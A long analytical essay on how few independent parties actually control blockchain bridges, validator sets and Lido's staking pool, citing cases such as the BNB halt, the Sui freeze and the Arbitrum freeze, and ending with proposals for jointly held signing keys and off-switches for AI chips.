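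The attackers did not need to steal a key. LayerZero's verifier is a committee of servers that each check a message before signing it, but LayerZero Labs holds all the signing keys and ran or chose the servers' information sources. A second verifier would have helped only if it had checked the transfer against different sources.

How KelpDAO changed its threshold matters at least as much as the threshold itself. Each application names one account, its *delegate*, that can change the verifiers and how many must agree. KelpDAO's delegate was an ordinary account controlled by a single private key, so moving from two verifiers to one required only one signature.

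LayerZero and KelpDAO blame each other. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026) describes the single verifier as KelpDAO's choice, made against LayerZero's advice to use several. KelpDAO replied that LayerZero had approved the arrangement, according to CoinDesk. According to OpenZeppelin, LayerZero's documentation did recommend several verifiers, but single-verifier arrangements were common and appeared in LayerZero's default reference materials.

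LayerZero Labs now refuses to sign as the only verifier for any application. KelpDAO also alleged that LayerZero's verifier shared administrators with one run by another company, Nethermind. If so, applications using both had less protection than they thought. CoinDesk had not verified this. According to LayerZero Labs, administrators can delay messages or take the operator's fees but cannot forge a confirmation. If both companies are right, the shared administrators could obstruct both verifiers but could not approve a false transfer.

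### BNB Smart Chain stops in five hours

In the next three cases the signers used their power openly, to stop a thief. On 6 October 2022 an attacker exploited a flaw in BNB Smart Chain's bridge and obtained 2 million newly created BNB, worth nearly $570 million. The attacker still had to move the coins to other networks before anyone stopped the chain.

Changpeng Zhao, then Binance's chief executive, wrote on Twitter, "We have asked all validators to temporarily suspend BSC" (Fortune, 2022). The organisation behind the network, BNB Chain (2022), said it had contacted validators "one by one" and that time zones had slowed the process. The network had 44 validators, 26 of them active. Nineteen joined the halt, according to Blockworks' *What It Takes to Halt a 'Decentralized' Blockchain Like Binance*.

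In a second statement four days later, BNB Chain (2022) put the time needed at around five hours. About $100 million had left the network by then, so the halt kept roughly 80 percent of the stolen coins on it. *BNB Smart Chain Resumes Operations After $100M Exploit* (2022) reports that the chain resumed at about 06:40 UTC on 7 October, after validators had installed software that fixed the flaw. BNB Chain promised a vote on whether to freeze the remaining coins, although the new software already stopped them from leaving the attacker's address.

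Zak Cole, a blockchain engineer, told Blockworks that the halt was "kind of sketchy". He said stopping a chain should require a great deal of coordination among unrelated, ideally anonymous validators. He compared the halt with Ethereum's response to the 2016 theft from The DAO, an investment fund. Ethereum's users debated for weeks before reversing the theft, and those who objected kept the old chain, now called Ethereum Classic.

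BNB Chain answered that a fast response benefits everyone and that users had welcomed it. It also denied that Binance was in charge, saying, "Nobody can control the decisions taken here, least of all Binance." The validators included Coinbase's cloud business and Figment, neither of which takes orders from Binance.

Zhao's request and BNB Chain's denial are compatible, because a validator can decline a request. Still, by BNB Chain's own count, eight validators could have stopped the chain, and it persuaded more than twice that many in one evening. Seven of the 26 did not take part. They may only have been asleep, but if some were asked and refused, that would be good evidence of independence.

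### Sui freezes and returns stolen coins

On 22 May 2025 an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, the largest exchange on the Sui network. The theft began at around 10:30 UTC, according to Coinlive, and Cetus suspended its contracts 50 minutes later. About $60 million had already left the network.

Each Sui validator has a configuration file that can list addresses whose transactions it will ignore. Validators added the attacker's addresses to these files without a vote or any change to the network's rules (Blockworks, *$160M in stolen funds puts Sui's decentralization to the test*). The freeze worked because validators that together hold more than a third of Sui's stake can block any address. Sui had 114 validators at the time, according to Coinlive's *Over $160 Million of $223 Million Stolen in Cetus DEX Hack*, but 19 entities together held more than a third of the stake, according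 to Chainflow (2025), itself a validator. By 23 May, validators had frozen $162 million.

Returning the money was harder, because only the attacker could sign for it. Mysten Labs, the company that develops Sui, proposed software that would let a chosen transaction skip the signature check. It withdrew the proposal within hours after an angry reaction. Five days after the theft, the Sui Foundation opened a vote on much the same idea. Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* (2025) sets out the rules:

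- Votes counted in proportion to stake, leaving out the Foundation's own.
- More than half of the stake had to vote yes or no, and the yes votes had to outnumber the no votes.
- Voting could last seven days, but could end after two if the remaining votes could not change a yes result.

Under these rules, validators with slightly more than a quarter of the stake could have approved the seizure, which is less than the third needed for the freeze. Enough validators would still have had to install the new software. In the actual vote, which closed after two days, validators with 90.9 percent of the stake voted yes.

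The upgrade let one address stand in for the attacker's for exactly two transactions, which moved the coins to a wallet with six keys. Cetus, the Sui Foundation and the security firm OtterSec held two keys each, and spending the money took four signatures. The wallet was in effect a two-of-three scheme, since any two of the bodies could move the money. Blocking took three refusals, so no single body could block the other two. The bodies were not entirely separate, though, because the Foundation was also lending Cetus money to repay its customers.

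Supporters argued that the case was clear and the money would otherwise have been lost. Chainflow compared the freeze to stopping the bleeding before treating an injury and voted to return the funds, but it thought the vote was rushed. People who delegate coins to a validator were supposed to influence the result by moving their stake, and two days gave them little time to learn how their validator would vote, let alone switch.

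Critics worried more about the precedent. In Jakobson's *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users*, Aryan Sheikhalian of the investment firm CMT Digital called the approach "freeze first, govern later" and warned that later interventions might be harder to justify. He did not think the vote threatened decentralisation, because validators had reached a genuine consensus, but said that acting on a government's request "would have been a different story". Marc Zeller, head of governance at the lending service Aave, said Aave would never operate on Sui.

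The disagreement is partly about how freely the validators chose. The Foundation told Blockworks that neither it nor Mysten Labs could block transactions or control validators. But a validator needed a stake of 30 million SUI, worth about $114 million, and Chainflow noted that many relied on coins the Foundation had delegated to them. A validator that might lose its place if the Foundation moved its coins has a strong reason to follow the Foundation's suggestions. Excluding the Foundation's stake from the count removed its direct votes but not this influence. Nothing on record shows that the Foundation threatened anyone, and the theft was so blatant that most validators would probably have agreed anyway.

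### Nine of twelve on Arbitrum

Part of the money from the rsETH theft went to Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions cheaply and settles them on Ethereum. Arbitrum has a Security Council of twelve members, and any nine of them can change its core software without a token-holder vote.

The council froze 30,766 ETH, worth over $71 million, late on 20 April 2026, New York time, according to The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit*. That was about 58 hours after the theft. Police or other investigators had given the council information about the thief's identity. Steven Goldfeder, whose company developed Arbitrum, said the council had at first leaned towards not intervening, Index.vn reported.

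Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes how the council's members altered a contract so that it could send a transaction in the attacker's name, moved the ether to an address nobody controls, and restored the original contract, all in one step. Releasing the ether requires a further decision by Arbitrum's governance.

Most replies on Arbitrum's forum praised the result, but several asked for rules. Robby Greenfield, a contributor, pointed out that the council had shown it could impersonate any address, and that nothing confined this power to thefts. He contrasted the council with Aave, where the ordinary voting process was too slow to adjust risk settings during the same crisis. Another contributor thought the council had acted within a narrow scope. It had, but nine signatures could also authorise a much broader action, and there were no published criteria for when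 the council could act.

### Nominal and actual control

The fourth column of the table gives the smallest number of controlling parties that could produce the result. Hours run from the start of the theft to the defenders' first known response, which was the discovery at Ronin, the announcement at Harmony and the sister's transfers at Multichain.

| Case | Nominal signers | Signatures required | Controlling parties needed | Hours to respond |
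|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, March 2022 | 9 | 5 | 1 | about 144 |
| Harmony, June 2022 | 5 | 2 | 1 | over 14 |
| BNB halt, October 2022 | 26 | 8 | at most 8 | about 5 |
| Multichain, July 2023 | several | unknown | 1 | 48 to 96 |
| Sui freeze, May 2025 | 114 | over a third of stake | at most 19 | within about a day |
| Sui recovery wallet, 2025 | 6 | 4 | 2 | – |
| rsETH, April 2026 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 58, by Arbitrum |
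| Arbitrum freeze, April 2026 | 12 | 9 | at most 9 | 58 |

In all four bridge thefts, access through one organisation or person was enough to take the funds. These bridges are not a random sample, because a bridge whose keys are held by one company is easier to rob and so more likely to appear in a list of thefts. Committees with independent members may be common but go unnoticed. The cases show that the nominal number of keyholders can greatly overstate the number of independent parties, but they don't show how often this happens.

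Larger committees did not respond more slowly. BNB Chain assembled 19 validators in five hours, whereas nine members of Arbitrum's council took more than two days. This may be because coins were leaving BNB Smart Chain by the minute, while the council needed time to decide whether to intervene and to prepare a precise intervention. It may also have helped that BNB Chain had an organisation that knew every validator and could ask each one directly. The same was true of Sui, where the Foundation helped coordinate the freeze. Such an organisation makes a committee quicker in an emergency, but a government or an attacker would also approach it first.

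Outsiders could have spotted only some of these weaknesses in advance. KelpDAO's single verifier and Harmony's threshold of two were visible on the ledger, but the public learned about Sky Mavis's leftover permission, Harmony's key storage and Zhaojun's cloud account only after the money was gone.

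## What has held concentration back?

The bridge operators tightened their rules only after thieves had emptied the bridges. Ethereum's users began arguing about remedies before any staking pool had abused its position. They first proposed that Lido, the largest pool, should limit itself.

### Lido votes on its own size

In May 2022, Shapovalov asked Lido's token holders whether to cap its share of stake, in *Should Lido on Ethereum be limited to some fixed % of stake?* Those who wanted a limit disagreed about the number. An Ethereum community organiser known as Superphiz asked pools to commit to running no more than 22 percent of validators. Instead of a ban, Vitalik Buterin suggested that a pool above 15 percent should keep raising its fees until it fell back below that share. Others would have allowed 33 percent.

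Suppose that every staker obeyed the limit. The table gives the fewest parties that could then act together to reach each threshold.

| Limit per party | Block finality (one third) | Outvote the rest (one half) | Finalise alone (two thirds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 percent | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 22 percent | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 33 percent | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Ryan West, an analyst quoted by Blockworks, interpreted the 22 percent proposal as addressing the last column, because three parties at the limit would together hold only 66 percent. Two of them acting together could still stop finality.

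Most opponents feared that exchanges would take whatever share Lido gave up. Ryan Berckmans, a forum member, answered that a limit could be reversed, and that even if a Coinbase token caught up with Lido, the resulting duopoly would be healthier. A trader known as Cobie thought a limit might be reasonable until depositors could withdraw, which became possible in 2023.

Voting ran from 24 June to 1 July. After four days, less than half a percent of the votes favoured a limit, according to The Defiant's *Lido Voters Reject Limiting Growth In Key Move For Eth2*, and CoinGape later put the figure at 0.19 percent. The vote was a poor test because the voters had a financial interest in growth. Lido kept 10 percent of staking rewards and sent half of that to the treasury the token holders control. A hundred wallets held about 95 percent of the tokens, according to the summary in Shapovalov's thread.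 The other pools had promised to limit themselves, but most would have had to grow more than tenfold before the limit affected them.

### A veto for depositors

Shapovalov wanted to restrict the power of Lido's token holders instead of the pool's size. According to the summary in his thread, that power was a risk because a proposal needed support from only 5 percent of all tokens, which cost about $60 million at the time, while the pool held ether worth almost $10 billion.

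Lido's answer, *dual governance*, took three years. In June 2025 holders of 53.6 million tokens voted for it, just above the 50 million required, and one holder with 1.18 tokens voted against, according to The Block's *Lido DAO votes to enable dual governance, giving stakers veto power* (2025). The scheme lets people who hold stETH, the token that represents deposits in the pool, delay the decisions of people who hold LDO, the governance token. Lido's *Dual Governance 101* describes the steps:

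1. Every decision waits four days before it takes effect.
2. If opponents lock up stETH worth 1 percent of the pool, the wait grows by five days. The extension rises with the amount locked, up to 45 days at 10 percent.
3. If 10 percent is still locked when the delay ends, no decision can take effect until those opponents have withdrawn their ether.

With 8.6 million ETH in the pool, the first threshold is 86,000 ETH, or about $200 million at October 2026 prices, and the second is about $2 billion. The delay matters because without it, token holders could have changed the rules long before a depositor got out when the queue to exit Ethereum staking reached nearly 50 days in September 2025.

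The scheme protects depositors better than it protects other users of Ethereum. In 2022, Danny Ryan feared that Lido's governors would make its operators coordinate to earn more from ordering transactions. Most of the extra income would go to the depositors, who would have little reason to object. A private request to the operators would also avoid the delay, which applies only to formal decisions.

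Small committees can override the veto, too. If a decision stays stuck for a long time, a "tiebreaker" made of three subcommittees can force it through when two of them agree, which takes as few as six of 17 signatures. A separate emergency committee can switch dual governance off. Four of its seven members can activate emergency mode, and five of another seven can then restore ordinary token voting. Lido set this power to expire on 20 June 2026, but *Extend Dual Governance Emergency Protection for one additional year* proposed keeping it until June 2027, partly because AI tools were finding more flaws in financial software. A flaw was also reported in dual governance itself. According to *[Security Disclosure] DG weakness reported through Immunefi (funds not at risk)*, once 10 percent had forced a block, anyone could have prolonged it, trapping the ether of people trying to leave. Lido's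 contributors planned to put a fix to a vote of the token holders. If opponents had forced a block before then, an upgrade would have needed the tiebreaker committee's help.

### New rules for Lido's operators

Until July 2026, the professional companies that run about 90 percent of Lido's stake put up no money of their own. A company that lost depositors' coins suffered damage to its reputation, but no rule made it pay. New rules (Lido, 2026) require these companies to post a bond, which the pool can draw on after slashing, long outages or the diversion of block income. A committee handles routine changes, which token holders can veto.

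The rules also sort operators into types and pay more to those who develop Ethereum's software or run machines in countries with few validators. These incentives may reduce the chance that one software bug or hosting company stops many validators at once, but they do not reduce Lido's share or the token holders' power to choose the operators.

A later phase may make Lido's operators less equal in size. Until now, the pool has sent new deposits to the operator with the fewest validators, which has kept the operators almost identical in size. From late 2026, Lido plans to allocate more stake to operators that charge less, post larger bonds or lock up governance tokens. Four Pillars expects competition to improve the service, and notes that a maximum stake per operator would limit the concentration a pure market would produce. That protection depends on where token holders set the maximum and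 whether they keep it.

Lido has also opened part of the pool to anyone who posts a bond. By July 2026 this section had about 335 active operators and 770,000 ETH, or 1.9 percent of all staked ether. Unlike the professional section, which has never had a limit, it can grow only to a set share of the pool, which the token holders raised to 7.5 percent in January 2026.

### Splitting one key among several operators

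With *distributed validator technology* (DVT), several operators can run one validator together. They split its signing key into shares, and the validator can vote only when enough of them sign. In the clusters that Lido introduced in 2024, seven operators shared each key and any five could sign, according to *Simple DVT*, an account by Obol, one of the two suppliers.

Suppose seven operators each run one seventh of a pool's validators. The table compares keeping their keys separate with having all seven share every key.

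| Operators acting together | Separate keys: validators they control | Shared keys: validators they can stop | Shared keys: validators they can misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 43% | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 57% | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 71% | 100% | 100% |

With shared keys, one or two dishonest or broken operators can do nothing, but three can stop the whole pool, where otherwise they could stop less than half of it. The arrangement suits a network where isolated failures and thefts are a bigger concern than collusion among several operators.

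Lido's experience suggests that the main obstacle is money. In May 2026 the forum post *Proposal* recommended closing 72 of the 82 clusters, and Lido has since closed them. Each operator earned 1 percent of the rewards on 80 validators, or about 0.7 ETH ($1,600) a year, and many were close to breaking even. Operators kept leaving. Lido's staff had replaced members 23 times, and another 11 clusters needed new members. Volunteers can still form clusters in the section open to everyone, but they have to find partners and post a bond.

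Split keys are common elsewhere. Lido DAO's *DVT Integration Guidelines for the Curated Module Node Operators* counts more than 140,000 validators that use them. That figure is a poor measure of how widely control is shared, because a single company can hold all the shares of its own keys to protect itself against a broken machine. Lido's new rules therefore treat clusters within one company and clusters among several as separate types. In January 2026, Buterin's *Native DVT for Ethereum staking* proposed building the technique into Ethereum's protocol because existing versions are hard to set up. An easier set-up would help small stakers, but the protocol still could not detect whether the shares belonged to different people.

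### Weights and limits that depend on accounts

A network could also give large stakes less voting power per coin. Motepalli and Jacobsen recalculated validators' voting weights on the ten networks they studied, using first the square root and then the logarithm of each validator's stake. The square root improved seven measures of concentration by an average of 51 percent, and the logarithm improved them by an average of 132 percent.

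These averages combine measures that are not comparable, since a Gini coefficient can fall by at most 100 percent while a Nakamoto coefficient can rise without limit. The number of validators needed to block finality is easier to interpret, so the table converts the published percentages back into numbers of validators.

| Network | Weight equals stake | Square root | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
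| Polygon | 4 | 9 | 30 |
| Celestia | 7 | 18 | 59 |
| Cosmos | 7 | 21 | 62 |
| BNB Smart Chain | 8 | 10 | 16 |
| Sui | 17 | 25 | 35 |
| Aptos | 22 | 32 | 54 |

The logarithmic rule comes close to giving every account one vote. On Cosmos, it would take 67 of 200 equal validators to block finality, and under the logarithmic rule it takes 62. The rule also has a technical defect, which is that the result depends on the unit of currency. A stake of 10,000 coins has twice the weight of a stake of 100 if the network counts in whole coins, but only 1.25 times the weight if it counts in millionths of a coin.

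All these gains assume that nobody reacts to the new rule, but a large holder can react by opening more accounts. If it divides a stake *S* equally among *n* accounts, its total weight under the square-root rule is

*n* × √(*S*/*n*) = √*n* × √*S*,

so four accounts have twice the weight of one. Suppose one holder has 1,600 coins and nine others have 400 each.

| Rule and accounts | Large holder's weight | Total weight | Large holder's share |
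|---|---|---|---|
| Weight equals stake | 1,600 | 5,200 | 30.8% |
| Square root, one account | 40 | 220 | 18.2% |
| Square root, four accounts of 400 | 80 | 260 | 30.8% |
| Square root, sixteen accounts of 100 | 160 | 340 | 47.1% |

With four accounts, the holder has the same share of the votes as under the ordinary rule. With sixteen it has almost half, which is far more, unless the others also split their stakes. A rule meant to restrain large holders would then favour whoever is best at running many accounts, usually a large company.

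Motepalli and Jacobsen know this, and assume that each extra account costs enough to make splitting unprofitable. If rewards are proportional to weight, deterring a holder from splitting a stake *S* into *n* accounts requires a cost per extra account above (√*n* − 1)/(*n* − 1) × √*S*, measured in units of reward. This minimum is highest for a split into two accounts, at 0.41 × √*S*, and it grows with the holder's stake. To deter a holder with 10,000 times as many coins as a small validator, an extra account would have to cost about 41 times the small validator's entire reward. If the cost is for equipment, small validators would have to pay it for their first account too, and none could afford to take part.

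Motepalli and Jacobsen suggest several ways to impose such a cost, including minimum deposits, limits on validators in one location and proof that each account belongs to a different person. Ethereum already has a minimum deposit, but Lido's main operators each ran almost 7,000 validators in late 2025. Proof of personhood would work better in principle, but it would end anonymous staking, and a company could still pay people to lend their identities. Motepalli and Jacobsen call the problem more socio-economic than technical and leave it unsolved.

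Cardano's limit on pool size fails to restrict operators for the same reason, since an operator whose pool reaches the limit can open another. The limit probably did some good by preventing the single giant pool that the theory predicts under proportional rewards.

### Foundations that choose validators

A foundation that holds many coins can avoid the problem of accounts by deciding case by case whom to support, as the Solana Foundation does when it delegates its coins to smaller validators. If large validators hold 36 of 100 staked coins and a foundation delegates 10 more to small ones, the large validators' share drops to 32.7 percent (36/110), just under a blocking share.

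The programme seems to have added validators to Solana without much increasing the number needed to block finality. In April 2025 the Foundation decided that for each validator it added to the programme, it would drop three that it had supported for at least 18 months and that had less than 1,000 SOL staked with them by anyone else. Within a year Solana lost more than a third of its validators, but its Nakamoto coefficient hardly changed. Other pressures, such as running costs, may have contributed to the loss.

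A foundation can also use its delegations to punish misconduct. The Solana Foundation removed validators involved in sandwich attacks from its delegation programme in June 2024, but attackers moved to other validators and the attacks continued. Delegations also make validators dependent on the foundation, as many of Sui's were at the time of the Cetus theft. A delegation programme lowers measured concentration but gives the foundation influence over many of the validators that the measure counts as independent.

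### Last resorts

Ethereum's inactivity leak drains the stake of absent validators, slowly at first and then faster, until the rest again hold two thirds of the total. A validator absent for *t* epochs of 6.4 minutes each keeps roughly *e*^(−*t*²/2²⁵) of its stake. Finality therefore returns after about four and a half days if 34 percent of the stake is absent, two weeks if 40 percent is, and three weeks if half is.

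The leak is the only remedy here that needs no agreement, no committee and no knowledge of who controls which key, so it works against anyone who blocks finality, however many accounts they use. But the protocol counts a validator as absent when its votes do not appear in the chain. A group with 60 percent of the stake could leave everyone else's votes out of its blocks, and the leak would then drain the honest validators' stake. After two weeks the group would have two thirds of the stake and could finalise blocks alone.

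At that point the honest validators would have to start a rival branch and persuade users to follow it. The leak helps them on that branch, because the attackers are absent from it. The attackers' stake has to shrink from 60 percent of the original total to 20 before the honest 40 percent makes up two thirds of what remains, which takes about four weeks and costs the attackers two thirds of their deposits. Each branch could eventually finalise its own blocks, and people outside the protocol would have to decide which one to treat as Ethereum.

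Users have moved to a fork before, when Ethereum reversed the DAO theft in 2016 and when Steem's users left for Hive. Ethereum would be harder to split now, because many companies issue tokens on it that can be redeemed for outside assets, and each issuer would have to choose which branch's tokens to redeem. Exchanges would have a large say in which coin customers could trade, and Binance and Coinbase are among the largest stakers. The threat of a fork is probably most credible against an open attack, and much less credible against a group that delays a few transactions.

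A narrower fork could target one pool. According to the summary in Shapovalov's thread, Ethereum's developers could change a few ledger entries to give the community control of Lido as a last defence against a hostile takeover, but nobody can be sure the community would agree. David Rodriguez, another analyst quoted by Blockworks, objected that such a fork would damage the property rights of Ethereum's developers and users. That objection is strong if Lido has merely grown large, but weak if someone has stolen control of it.

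### Changes aimed at block builders

None of these measures affects the companies that assemble most of Ethereum's blocks. Developers have planned two protocol changes that would. *Enshrined proposer-builder separation*, planned for an upgrade called Glamsterdam, would move the sale of blocks from outside software into the protocol. A builder would lock up a deposit and sign a bid, the proposer would include the bid in its block, and the builder would then publish the transactions. A committee of validators would vote on whether the transactions arrived in time. The proposer would receive its payment from the builder's deposit even if the builder published nothing, so neither side would need a relay.

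This would remove the relays' power to filter transactions, but it would not reduce the builders' main advantage. Titan and its rivals win blocks largely because they receive transactions that nobody else sees, and the protocol cannot force anyone to share them.

*Inclusion lists*, planned for the following upgrade, Hegotá, would limit a dominant builder's ability to exclude transactions. In each slot, 16 randomly chosen validators would each publish a list of transactions they had seen in the public waiting area. Other validators would refuse to vote for a block that left out a listed transaction if the block still had room for it. If a fraction *f* of validators refuses to list a transaction, the chance that all 16 leave it out is about *f*¹⁶. If 90 percent refuse, this chance is about 19 percent, and the transaction would wait about 15 seconds on average. Without lists, it would wait an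 average of two minutes if 90 percent of blocks excluded it.

The lists would work only while validators holding most of the stake enforce them, so they offer no protection against a majority of validators. They would guarantee a transaction a place in the block but not a position within it, and listed transactions are visible to everyone, so an attacker could still sandwich them. Ethereum had made neither change by April 2026, when Titan was building almost half of its blocks. Any reduction in that share is still only a prediction, and separation seems unlikely to cause one, judging by its mechanics alone.

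### Why Lido's share fell

Most of the deliberate remedies cannot have caused the fall in Lido's share from 32.5 percent in May 2022. Token holders rejected a cap. The share had already fallen to 25.7 percent when they approved dual governance in June 2025, and to 20.7 percent before operators had to post bonds. Lido was also still trying to grow. In November 2025 it told its token holders to expect its new products to increase its market share within months (Lido 2025). Lido's Will Shannon nevertheless told Sandmark the following June that the decline was a sign of a healthier network.

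Public pressure is harder to rule out. In *Figment Outpaces Rivals in Ether Staking Growth, Lido's Decline Eases Dominance Concerns* (2025), Darren Langley, general manager of the rival pool Rocket Pool, credited "a big community effort" to keep Lido below one third. He had an interest in saying so, but the campaign may have mattered in 2023, when Lido was within a percentage point of the threshold and a few large depositors could have taken it across. It is a less convincing explanation for the later fall, because Coinbase's share shrank even faster and no comparable campaign had asked it to limit itself.

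The better explanation, as Four Pillars (2026) argues, is that the rest of the market grew faster than Lido did. By June 2026 Lido had 8.6 million of the 41.5 million ETH staked, or about 21 percent, which was below the 22 percent limit it had refused to adopt. Its share took about four years to fall that far, and for most of that time Lido was large enough to block finality with the help of one other big staker.

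Bitmine had about 4.7 million ETH staked by then. Without that stake, Lido's share would have been 23.4 percent, so a single buyer accounts for almost a quarter of Lido's decline. Competition reduced the largest party's share more than any rule did, but part of the reduction came from Bitmine, which gained more than a tenth of the votes.

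## How would jointly held keys to AI chips work?

Ethereum users argue about limits for large stakers who already hold their keys. Jointly held keys to AI chips are still only proposals, so who signs and how many signatures it takes can still change. The most detailed proposals date from 2025 and differ mainly in what happens to the chips when the keyholders disagree.

### A processor that guards the chip

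In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a security system called a *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or flexHEG. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a *guarantee processor*, which would sit between the chip and the outside world and could read all data passing between them. If anyone tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also permanently disable the chip.

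The guarantee processor could prove claims about the chip's work without revealing the details, for example that training a model took less than a stated amount of computation. It could also enforce rules, such as blocking a very large training run unless the model passes safety checks. An agreement that relies only on proofs needs no jointly held key, because a state that breaks it faces retaliation from the others. Rules that the processor enforces do need a key, because somebody has to be able to change them. Petrie and colleagues would allow the holder of that power to be anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

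### Signing and expiry

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give a simple configuration for enforced rules. The *approvers*, whose signatures are needed to change or renew the rules, would probably be major states or groups of states. The manufacturer would store their public keys, which can check signatures but not produce them, in each guarantee processor during assembly. Three conditions then apply:

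- New rules take effect only if every approver signs them.
- Every set of rules expires after a period written into it, for example three months.
- Some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, can extend the current rules without changing them.

Suppose a set of rules expires on 31 March. If all the approvers sign a replacement before then, chips that install it run under the new rules. If they can't agree on a replacement but a majority signs an extension, the old rules continue. If neither happens, the device's internal clock runs out and the chip locks.

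The expiry date forces owners to install updates. Without an expiry date, a state could put off installing a stricter rule until everyone else had installed it, and then be the only one able to break it. Early versions might last only a month so that approvers could quickly correct faults in the software.

The table applies the usual k-of-n arithmetic to this configuration, with a majority needed for an extension.

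| Approvers | Refusals that block new rules | Signatures that extend old rules | Refusals that let the chips lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 | 6 | 5 |

The extension gives no protection if there are only two approvers, because a majority of two is both. Under an agreement between two blocs, say one led by the United States and one by China, either side could shut down all the chips whenever the rules came up for renewal.

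Aarne and Petrie prefer unanimity for new rules because it stops any group of states from using the system for its own political ends. But unanimity also lets the approver most willing to take risks decide how strict the rules can be. Adding approvers makes this worse and slows every decision. Smaller states might also have little reason to join, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that a bloc of them could act together as one approver.

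### Votes instead of signatures from everyone

The alternative is a k-of-n scheme in which states vote on new rules, and some states might have more votes than others. Even a large multinational company might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote.

Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto. Without a veto, the others could pass a rule that slows down a type of chip or model used mainly by one state, perhaps over a political disagreement or to make a leading developer share its technology.

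They put the votes needed for a veto at *n* − *k*, one short of the usual *n* − *k* + 1. Suppose three large states have 20 votes each and 40 small states have one each, for a total of 100. If a change needs 80 votes, *n* − *k* is 20, but when one large state votes no, the other 80 votes can still pass the change. A large state has a veto only if the threshold is at least 81.

As more states get a veto, the approval threshold must rise towards unanimity. A state needs *n* − *k* + 1 of the *n* votes to block a decision that requires *k*. If *m* states each have a veto, they need *m*(*n* − *k* + 1) votes together, which can't exceed *n*. The threshold *k* must therefore be at least *n* + 1 − *n*/*m*. Out of 100 votes, that is 51 for two states with vetoes, 68 for three and 81 for five.

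A state might still accept a scheme without a veto if it cannot tell whether it would be in the majority or on the receiving end of a future vote. Some states may also want a supermajority to be able to restrain one that is becoming too powerful. Aarne and Petrie mention two technical protections that would make this easier to accept:

- A *baseline ruleset* would let chips whose rules have expired continue with small-scale work, so an outvoted state could reject the new rules and fall back on the baseline.
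- Rules about future rules could exclude certain kinds of abuse in advance.

Both are hard to build. A precise test for whether a rule disadvantages a particular state is difficult to write, and a major state would probably not accept indefinite exclusion from frontier AI research, whatever else the baseline allowed.

### Two approvers against a third

Aarne and Petrie warn that an extension rule can be used for extortion. In their example, two of three approvers must sign an extension. If two refuse, every chip locks when the rules expire, so those two can make demands of the third.

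The two would lose the use of their own chips too if they carried out the threat, but the rules seem to let them avoid this. An extension is a signed message, and Aarne and Petrie point out in another context that a few approvers might secretly sign one and use it only in their own data centres. Two of the three approvers could do that here, keeping their own chips running while the third approver's chips locked. The danger is also greater if one approver has found a way around the restrictions on its own chips, since a shutdown would then hurt only the others.

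Changing the number of signatures needed for an extension exchanges this problem for another. With three approvers, the possibilities are:

| Signatures needed to extend | Approvers who must refuse for the chips to lock | Approvers who can secretly keep old rules alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |

If one signature is enough, only all three approvers together can threaten a shutdown. But an approver could agree to a stricter rule in public and privately renew the old rule for itself. If all three must sign, no approver can do this without the others, but each can threaten a shutdown alone.

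Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could report which version of the rules they run and be unable to return to an older one. This helps only with chips that the owner makes available for checking. They also suggest that each approver keep its key in a device that numbers every signature, so that the approver cannot sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

They also consider accepting that any major state could shut everything down. If AI development puts everyone at risk, there is a case for requiring every major state's consent. This would be more practical if the veto covered only chips used for research. Chips that run critical services could keep running under baseline rules that prevented their use for AI research.

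### Three signatures a week

Vitalik Buterin proposes a simpler scheme in *d/acc* (2025). Industrial-scale AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that lets it keep running only if it receives signatures from three major international bodies every week. At least one of the bodies must have no military ties. The bodies would use their signatures only to decide whether large-scale AI computing continues, not to approve any particular rules.

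Buterin would support this only if he were convinced that making people legally liable for harm was not enough. The aim would be to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare.

The signatures would not be tied to particular devices, so the bodies could not authorise one data centre without authorising all of them. Buterin adds that the hardware could require cryptographic proof that the signatures are on a public blockchain. This would prevent the private extension described above, because any signature that kept one data centre running would be available to all the others.

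Each of the three bodies could stop the world's large AI chips by itself, and so could a lost key or a missed deadline. If each body independently has a 1 percent chance of failing to sign in any given week, the chance of at least one stoppage in a year is 79 percent. If any two signatures were enough, the chance would be about 1.5 percent, but a deliberate pause would need two bodies to agree. Requiring all three signatures only once a quarter, with the same 1 percent chance of failure each time, would reduce the risk to 11 percent, but a pause could then take up to three months to begin.

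Buterin argues that the ability to pause would do developers little harm until somebody used it. He sees the inconvenience of a weekly connection as an advantage, because it would create strong pressure against extending the scheme to consumer devices. The military, which he considers the most likely source of a catastrophe, would be harder to exempt than under an ordinary law. He acknowledges that the scheme is a stopgap, because he expects that what takes a supercomputer today will run on a laptop in about five years.

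### A licence for every chip

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes circuits that could enforce a permission of this kind. Thousands of small security blocks would be spread across each chip, and each would control a minor but necessary part of its operation. The process has four steps:

1. A block generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
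2. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature and increases its usage allowance.
4. The allowance falls with each operation. When it reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip until a new licence arrives.

The permission has to lapse by default because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to an offline chip in an unknown location. The circuits would take up little room, since ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would total 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip.

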